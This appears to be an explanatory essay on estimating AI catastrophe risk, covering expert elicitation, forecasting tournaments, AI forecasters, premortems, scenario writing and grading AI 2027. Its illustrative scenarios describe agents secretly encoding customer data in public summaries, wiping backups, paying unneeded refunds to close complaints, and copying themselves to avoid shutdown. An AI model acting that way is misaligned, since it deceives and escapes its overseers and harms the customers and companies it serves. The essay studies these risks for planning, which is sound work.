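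Experiments can test individual steps in a risk model. Researchers can give some novices an AI model and others none, set both groups the same hacking task, and compare the difference in results with the difference the risk model assumed. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions before the results come in. One of their risk models already predicts that once AI models master a benchmark called BountyBench, one kind of ransomware attack will rise substantially per criminal group, enough for security firms to see. If the firms see no rise, the risk model needs revising. A rise would be harder to interpret, because attackers, defenders and AI models are all changing at the same time.

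Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts small, common accidents. If the company's model predicts that the mail filter will stop about 20 customer files a year, but the log shows 200, the model is wrong about a part of the chain that large accidents share. A match is weaker evidence, because the worst accidents may happen in ways that small ones never do.

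## How well people forecast events without precedent

Many of the numbers in a risk model are judgements. The team that put a 50% chance on an outsider finding the misplaced customer file was guessing, because it had no data on how quickly strangers read the company's published code. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe consist almost entirely of such guesses. Researchers have developed careful ways to collect them, and since 2022 there has been a growing record of how forecasts about AI turn out.

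### From separate opinions to one estimate

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. Suppose a company wants to estimate the chance that its AI agent will wipe a backup next year. A facilitator might pick eight people who know different parts of the problem, such as backup engineers and researchers who study how agents misbehave. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and the field in question, and that even those who do struggle without test results or past incidents to start from.

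The facilitator then has to word the question so that everyone interprets it the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, got this wrong in 2025. It asked a panel of AI experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute corrected the wording.

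Before the real question, the facilitator may ask the experts ten or more calibration questions, such as how many files the agent deleted in March. The company knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow.

The experts then separately estimate the chance of a wiped backup, so that nobody copies the first person to speak. They explain their reasons, discuss their differences and estimate again. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, this exchange is anonymous and runs over several rounds. Anonymity weakens the influence of a senior colleague and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Participants can still drift towards the majority, so the group may converge on a wrong number. *Artificial General Intelligence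 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that Delphi studies traditionally take a long time and lose experts before they finish.

Someone still has to combine the final answers, and a simple average gives an overconfident expert as much say as anyone else. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a correction in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), which weights each expert by performance on the calibration questions:

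$$w = C \times I$$

*C* is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, and *I* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose *C* falls below a cut-off can get no weight. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain nine of ten answers and another's contain five. In a simplified version of the score, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the first about 65% of the time, and at least as badly as the second about 0.16% of the time. Even if the second expert's ranges are narrow enough to give twice the first's *I*, the first gets about 200 times the weight.

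Cooke's method assumes that someone who forecasts file deletions well also forecasts wiped backups well, which is plausible. But nobody can write calibration questions about anything very similar to an AI takeover.

When researchers lack calibration scores, they usually report the mean or median of the experts' estimates, and this choice can affect the result more than discussion among the experts does. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%.

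### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mainly on political and economic questions whose answers become known within a couple of years.

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them with teammates. They could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

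Rose Hadshar, in a summary that she wrote with the Institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

"Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The table covers 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

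The groups were much closer on some other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observes that they used history similarly where there was any, such as when forecasting how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about events that had never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. This is roughly what one would expect if both groups were competent but lacked evidence about the unprecedented events.

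The small percentages should also be treated with some caution, because the answer format may affect them. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a separate survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The two versions may also have used different examples, which could explain part of the gap. A member of the Institute's staff replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. This is likely, but the effect could be much smaller and still matter.

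### What four months of argument changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, although the organisers had hoped that the two would learn from each other. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

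The format may have contributed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. This time they discussed only AI, for eight weeks, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed even to this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had received after GPT-4's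 release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The two groups also have broadly similar expectations for the period up to 2030. They looked for questions that would be settled by then and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by only about 1.2.

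The two groups disagreed most about how quickly AI would change the world. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

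The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views more than theory would. The break-in at Hugging Face may be such a demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

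| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each row, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives the factor by which the result favours the experts' view of AI progress. The four results aren't independent, because they all went the same way for much the same reason. If they amount to a single test, the factor is somewhere between 2 and 4. If they were independent, the four factors could be multiplied together, which would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

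The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in technologies where it didn't come. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect their own fields to move fast, and AI did move fast.

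Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The Institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). By asking the same people repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind and when, which they can't learn from a one-off survey.

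So far the panel seems to be underestimating AI progress again. In results the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, results that came out after the survey closed suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

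The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, the first to repeat a question from the opening round in 2025. The question was how AI will affect human society by 2040. The Institute also asked the panel for near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Those forecasts may give another early check on whether the panel is still too cautious.

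A team that uses such forecasts should probably expect AI to become capable sooner than the median expert predicts. It is hard to judge how much sooner, and the team could overcorrect if progress slows.

### The missing record on harm

The evidence above concerns forecasts of what AI can do. There is almost no record of how well people forecast whether AI will go on to kill people. The tournament's resolved questions included some on nuclear and biological weapons, but the Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur.

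Waiting won't help much to show which group forecasts better. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. If humanity survives until 2100, the factor favouring their extinction forecast would still be only 1.03. Reaching a combined factor of 20 would take about 112 independent questions like the 2100 one, all ending without the event. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence but would come too late to be useful.

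Better forecasts of AI capability wouldn't settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. So most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, which no benchmark measures.

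In a Delphi study for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to lead to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave all 24 more than a 5% chance even if people made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

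This is far higher than the 0.35% risk by 2030 that AI experts gave in the tournament. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The MIT study counted events that caused a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. The MIT study also reports means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the tournament's figures are medians.

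Taken together, the MIT figures are still remarkable, since 18 independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks, weapon development, and mass harm" could describe the same event, for example, so the experts may believe the overall risk is lower. One can't calculate their overall estimate from the published percentages.

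The study's 2030 deadline makes it easier to check than most, but five years without such harms wouldn't refute it, because the higher figures assume that nobody takes further precautions, and companies have already changed their practices since the July break-in. People would also argue about whether democratic norms had collapsed. Questions about smaller harms, such as how many companies will report an agent breaking into an outside system next year, would build up a track record faster.

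### AI systems as forecasters

If human experts are scarce and slow, AI systems might do some of the forecasting, and they have improved quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Earlier systems had done much worse. *LEAP* (September 2026), which is unrelated to the Institute's panel of the same name, reported a method that improved the forecasts of all five language models it tried on another benchmark, FutureX, by 3.6 to 18.1 points. The method improved the Brier score, a standard measure of error, for three of the five.

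The claim that an AI system forecasts at "superforecaster level" is more modest than it sounds. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers usually compare a system with the combined answers of several good forecasters on a few hundred questions. In the ForecastBench comparison, an average of eight superforecasters answered each question. The Institute reported that the median superforecaster expects AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the full report gives a very different picture from that summary. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

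A model can do well on these benchmarks by learning how often ordinary events happen. Many of the questions come from markets or regularly updated data, and the model's training data includes thousands of similar cases. It includes no cases of an AI takeover, only what people have written about the possibility.

The scoring also hides errors about rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 1% and a system says 0.1%, the mistake adds on average

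$$(0.01 - 0.001)^2 = 0.000081$$

to its score on that question. On one set of ForecastBench questions, superforecasters scored 0.111 and the public scored 0.145, a gap about 400 times larger. A system could therefore underestimate every rare disaster by a factor of ten and still match the superforecasters.

Risk modellers want to use language models in place of human experts because they are cheap and always available. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that the models' risk estimates sometimes correlate closely with those of human experts. But correlation only means that the two rank risks similarly. It would be perfect even if all of a model's estimates were a tenth of the expert's. The workshop report also cites findings that language models do better on well-documented situations and that different models give inconsistent answers. For an AI catastrophe, it's also unclear whether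 a model should match the experts or the superforecasters, since the two groups disagree so much.

For now, a language model seems useful for estimating routine inputs, such as how often criminals send phishing emails, and for pointing out steps that a team forgot. Its estimate for an unprecedented step counts as only one more opinion, even if the team asks it a hundred times.

### Does a good record earn trust?

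People who trust superforecasters on unprecedented risks can argue that a track record is the only check available on claims about a year as distant as 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new tournaments, therefore recommends holding participants strictly accountable for their short-term accuracy. The habits that make people accurate, such as looking for base rates and noticing their own overconfidence, ought to help with any question. Experts on AI risk, meanwhile, chose their field partly because they were worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

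Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' forecasts, also provides some evidence. Participants who scored better gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. Superforecasters also scored better, but mainly because they could predict one another, which may only reflect that they are a small community whose members talk a lot.

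One argument against trusting superforecasters on unprecedented events is that they succeed by relying on the past. The past is usually a good guide, but by definition it fails for unprecedented events, so a habit that helps on most questions could mislead forecasters on the most important one. The AI benchmarks look like a mild example of this. The tournament also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on any long-term risk. If good judgement led people towards one answer about extinction, some correlation should have appeared.

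That last result is weaker than it looks, because the sample had only 38 questions and nearly all the participants were good forecasters, which makes the effect of skill hard to detect. It also can't show whose views on extinction are correct. Still, anyone who wants to treat a good record on one kind of question as evidence of skill on another has to show that the skill carries over, and nobody has. On present evidence, a forecaster's good record on AI benchmarks should give their views more weight on when a capability will arrive, but very little extra weight on what will follow.

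A safety team that needs a number should therefore report the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% separately. An average would be a figure that neither group believes, and it would hide their eightfold disagreement, which is the most important fact about the estimate.

The difference may matter less for decisions than for the argument. When the Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

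## Writing scenarios for events that have never happened

Forecasters can only estimate the chance of an event that somebody has described to them. If the company asks eight experts how likely its agent is to wipe a backup, it learns nothing about the leak through word choice. Writing a scenario, which is a specific sequence of events leading to an outcome, gives people another event to ask about. People write scenarios for planning, and needn't believe that events will unfold that way.

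A scenario can be useful before anyone has estimated its probability. A team that has read a story about agents encoding customer details in their summaries can check old summaries for signs of this, rehearse a response, or stop training the agents on one another's text. The team couldn't do any of this if it had only a 1% estimate for "some other kind of leak".

### Three ways to find a story

In a premortem, a group assumes that a plan has already failed and explains why. Suppose a company wants its AI agent to handle refunds. The leader tells the group to imagine that six months have passed and the company had to withdraw the agent. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, and then they take turns reading them out. An accountant has written that the agent learned refunds close complaints quickly, so it began paying customers who had only asked a question. She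 might have kept quiet in a planning meeting, where objecting to the boss's project can look disloyal, but in a premortem everyone is expected to look for flaws.

Collins's *The premortem* describes a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were, so if a team's list grows from ten reasons to thirteen, the extra three could be valuable or worthless. In 2007 the psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the premortem, wrongly cited the result as a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly. Supporters of the exercise often make the same mistake when they say it makes people 30% better at identifying why a plan will fail.

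When the goal is to collect possible events, a longer list is still somewhat useful, since the team can discard weak entries later. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence. However, people also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. A safety team might therefore list several brilliant attackers but omit a backup that the agent can open with its own password. The leader could ask each person for at least one reason for failure that begins with a decision the team made, although nobody seems to have tested this.

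A writer can also work backwards, starting from one outcome and building a history for it. This resembles a fault tree, but the writer follows a single route and gives every step a date and a person. Suppose a newspaper prints the addresses of 5,000 customers on 1 June, and the company's logs show no forbidden message. The addresses must have left in messages that the company allowed. The agents' public summaries are the only allowed messages that outsiders could have read, so by April somebody had learned to decode them. The agents must have picked up a code, perhaps after the company started training them on one another's text in February, a change that an engineer had approved in January.

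The writer asked what must already have been true, and so found a new mechanism and a decision that could have gone differently. But someone still has to supply the outcome, and the writer may be tempted to stop at the first history that fits it. Writing two different histories for each outcome makes stopping early less likely.

A team can rely less on what comes to mind by using a grid of factors to write scenarios. The team chooses factors that can vary separately, lists a few values for each, and combines the values. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed this approach, called morphological analysis, in the 1940s.

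| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who starts it | An outsider; an employee; nobody |
| How the data leaves | Mail; shared notebook; published text |
| How long it takes | Minutes; days; months |
| Who notices first | The monitoring system; a customer; nobody |

This small grid has 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The team can shorten the list by removing pairs of values that can't occur together. For example, if the company doesn't monitor the notebook, the monitoring system can't be first to notice a leak there, which rules out nine combinations. Checking pairs remains practical for grids with too many combinations to check individually. Eight factors with four values each give 65,536 combinations but only 448 pairs.

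In one of the remaining combinations, nobody starts the leak, the data gets out in published text over several months, and a customer notices first. The grid doesn't include a mechanism, so someone has to write one. Perhaps the agent improves the company's public help pages by adding examples from real conversations. The team would probably not have thought of this when listing attacks, because there is no attacker and no single large leak. However, the grid is limited to the values people put in it, and some combinations will lead only to contrived stories.

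### From a story to an expected loss

Once a team has a scenario, someone has to judge how much attention it deserves. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The invented car bomb in Atlanta comes from an exercise the government requires them to complete, and the instructions specify the street corner, time and wind direction. An insurer can use these details to find which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area, then estimate property damage, lost business and medical costs for an attack that has never happened in any city.

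Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for advanced AI, in a cycle with six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real incidents and update their estimates for those.
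4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

The story has to name who acts, what they do, in what order and where. The most useful stories also contain a turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. Someone can then plan to take that action. In the story about the newspaper, the turning point is the engineer's approval in January, and the company could respond by requiring an outside review before anyone trains agents on one another's text.

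To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from the insurers' formula for total losses, in which the average yearly total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. An analyst who uses only the record takes both numbers from past events. Their estimator adds a second term for events that people have imagined:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \lambda_O\,\xi_O + \lambda_I\,\xi_I$$

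Here λ is the expected number of events per year, ξ is the average loss, and *O* and *I* mean observed and imagined. The invented figures below are for a larger company whose agents have leaked files before.

| Event | Expected number per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent leaks a file (observed) | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Every copy of the agent leaks files at once (imagined) | 0.01 | $20 million | $200,000 |
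| An agent destroys the orders and the backup (imagined) | 0.02 | $10 million | $200,000 |

The record alone gives an estimated loss of $100,000 a year, and adding the imagined loss of $400,000 raises the estimate to $500,000. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who does no formal exercise but happens to notice a fraction π of the imagined risk. If π is a half, that analyst estimates $300,000. The shortfall is (1 − π) times the imagined loss. Carpenter and colleagues expect π to grow as people notice more of the risk on their own, so formal scenario writing helps most in the early years.

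They call this shortfall a bias, but it is a bias relative to their own estimate and not relative to the truth. Adding a loss to a total always makes the total bigger. Whether it also makes the total more accurate depends on how good the underwriters' guesses are. If the true expected loss from an imagined event is *s* and the underwriters say *e*, leaving the event out gives an error of *s*, and including it gives an error of |*e* − *s*|. Considering only events that someone has described, and assuming that the other estimates are right, including the event brings the total closer to the truth only if

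$$0 < e < 2s$$

If the underwriters put both imagined losses in the table five times too high, the true total is $180,000. An estimate from the record alone is then $80,000 too low, while the combined estimate is $320,000 too high. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes and concede that there is no real catastrophe to check the underwriters against. But their model assumes that the mistakes average out to zero, and experts can be wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction about events that nobody has seen.

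The terrorism exercise doesn't settle this, because insurers in it mainly estimate losses, not how likely the attack is. They also have records to base those estimates on, since they know which buildings they cover. For an AI catastrophe, they would have to estimate both the losses and the likelihood, with much less information about either. So the exercise is good evidence that an institution can write invented disasters and have professionals estimate the losses year after year, but hardly any evidence that those professionals can estimate the odds.

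The proposal also deliberately leaves out slow harm, because its model separates sudden catastrophes from gradual changes and covers only the catastrophes. Nobody would write a story about an agent that spends three years closing complaints without answering them. Carpenter and colleagues show that there is a best round at which to stop, but a company can find it only by comparing the cost of the next story with its value, which nobody can know before thinking of the story.

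Another drawback of publishing the scenarios is that criminals can read them. An AI system trying to cause harm might also choose a method that people hadn't written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would prevent other companies from learning from them.

### Why writers shouldn't set the odds

A person who has spent a month working out how AI could bring down a power grid may find the scenario convincing. Carpenter and colleagues worry about that person also estimating its probability, since an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology without good reason. They want a separate group to read the scenario sceptically and feel free to call it wildly improbable.

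In their analysis, separating the writers from the underwriters works if the underwriters become more sceptical as the imagined disaster gets larger. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can make matters worse, because a person who ignored the exercise would avoid the error. Their argument therefore shows that separation helps if the underwriters are calm and competent. They assume this and don't test it. They also assume that the two groups work independently, and leave for later work what happens when each learns from the other.

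Separating scenario writers from estimators may have drawbacks. A writer may know why a step that seems odd is plausible, while an underwriter who has never seen an agent use another agent's permissions may give that step a 1% probability out of ignorance. People who price insurance also have a stake in the estimate if they sell the insurance. A reasonable compromise is to let the estimators question the writers about facts but keep the writers out of the room when the estimators choose their numbers.

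Researchers could easily test on smaller events whether different people should write scenarios and estimate their odds. They could collect 200 stories about incidents that might happen within a year, such as an agent deleting a company's production database. The writers would estimate the odds of their own stories coming true in that time, and people who hadn't written any would estimate the odds for the same stories. If the writers' estimates turned out much too high and the other group's didn't, that would support giving the two tasks to different people.

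### Detail makes a story feel likelier

Separate estimators still have to read the story, and reading a detailed one can be enough to distort their judgement. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47%, more than three times as high, to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year.

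That can't be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. For any two events,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination, and 85% judged that she was more likely to be a "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a "bank teller". In another experiment from the same paper, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

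The main objection to scenarios is that each added detail makes the exact story less probable but may make it more convincing. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable is unlikely to estimate a figure that low. The forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written the stories and weren't attached to them, so having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probability wouldn't have protected them.

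Several psychologists have argued that the experiments exaggerate the error. Readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer makes sense. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share who made the error fell to 57%, so misreading probably explains some of the errors but not most of them.

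The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people reason better about numbers of cases than about the probability of a single one. Tversky and Kahneman's own results give this some support. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of students made the error of giving the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) disagreed about the question and ran experiments on it together. They still found the error in some versions that asked about numbers of people, so asking about cases helps but doesn't always prevent it.

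The two estimates in Istanbul were inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show which was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have rated a break in relations as more likely because the story reminded them of a way it could happen. If so, the group without the story had overlooked a cause, as people did with the shortened fault tree for the car that wouldn't start. Scenarios are written to bring such causes to mind, which matters more when the risk is unfamiliar. Reading one therefore helps a safety team list possible causes, but the team has to be careful when using it to estimate probabilities.

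A team can check whether a detailed story has distorted its estimates by asking for a broader estimate first. Before the estimators see the story, they estimate how many of 1,000 similar companies will have customer details leak through published text next year. Suppose they say two. They then read the story about the help pages and estimate how many of the 1,000 will have a leak of that kind. If they say five, the estimates conflict, because the first number should already include those leaks. They then have to raise the first number if they had forgotten a cause, or lower the second if the story had made the leak seem too likely. The number for the wider event belongs in the risk model, because a company needs protection against more than the exact sequence in the story.

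### A premortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security, published a premortem on a large terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of its authors, explains it in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He and his co-authors wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens anyway, to better inform the debate afterwards.

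They count a terrorist attack as a major event if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Casper says they took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. The definition lets people agree later on whether the event has occurred, which many scenarios don't allow. But it is broad, because meeting either threshold is enough. It covers both a cyberattack that costs companies over $1 billion and injures nobody, and a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people, though the two would need very different preparations.

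In the premortem, Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter, or a poorly protected closed model, which people can reach only through its developer. He thinks a company can protect a closed model well, though not perfectly, by combining the best protections: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring both conversations and users. Open models are much harder to protect, because people can remove the safeguards and share the result. He says Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 such altered models.

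Officials can use this conclusion to decide where to direct their effort, but it is fairly unlikely to be proved wrong. It rules out only attacks that use well-protected closed models, so most possible attacks would seem to confirm it. Casper's statement that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. He is more specific about cyberattacks. Open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks an open model might match the hacking skills of mid-2026's leading closed models by around Christmas. People can check that claim soon. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far.

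*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, is more sceptical. It quotes the complaint that claims about AI and terrorism often come from worst-case speculation and not from demonstrated use, and it predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The complaint is accurate about the evidence, but a lack of demonstrated use doesn't rule out an attack without precedent, which is the kind a premortem is meant to consider. Gradual effects can also be large. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that earlier technologies changed terrorism considerably, as when digital networks gave loosely organised groups a global reach.

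CSIS also expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open models instead of building their own, so better safeguards on those models would be worth having on either view. The disagreement matters more for how much to spend, which the premortem doesn't claim to answer.

A prominent scenario can also draw attention away from others. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat from al-Qaeda. They already had a detailed story about who would threaten the United States. A government that prepares only for the Belfer Center's scenario could likewise discount the risk of a catastrophe that involves no terrorist.

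### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which a small team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, is probably the best-known AI scenario. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who didn't check the date could mistake a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

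Unlike most scenarios, AI 2027 included numbers that people could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI systems score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
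| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June | October |
| Its rivals are three to nine months behind | At most about two months behind |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected speed, and that most of the story's descriptions were on schedule. In the story, AI systems begin their rapid climb at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and finish it 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, the climb would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51 months, in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrive at a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

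The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, averaged within categories first to keep computing power from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group also had to decide whether to grade its original model or the graph it had published, which contained an error. For the length of programming task that AI systems can complete, progress ran at 1.04 times the speed predicted by the model and 0.66 times the speed shown in the graph. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025, which made progress on this measure look further behind. It comments that this last grade is arguably too harsh.

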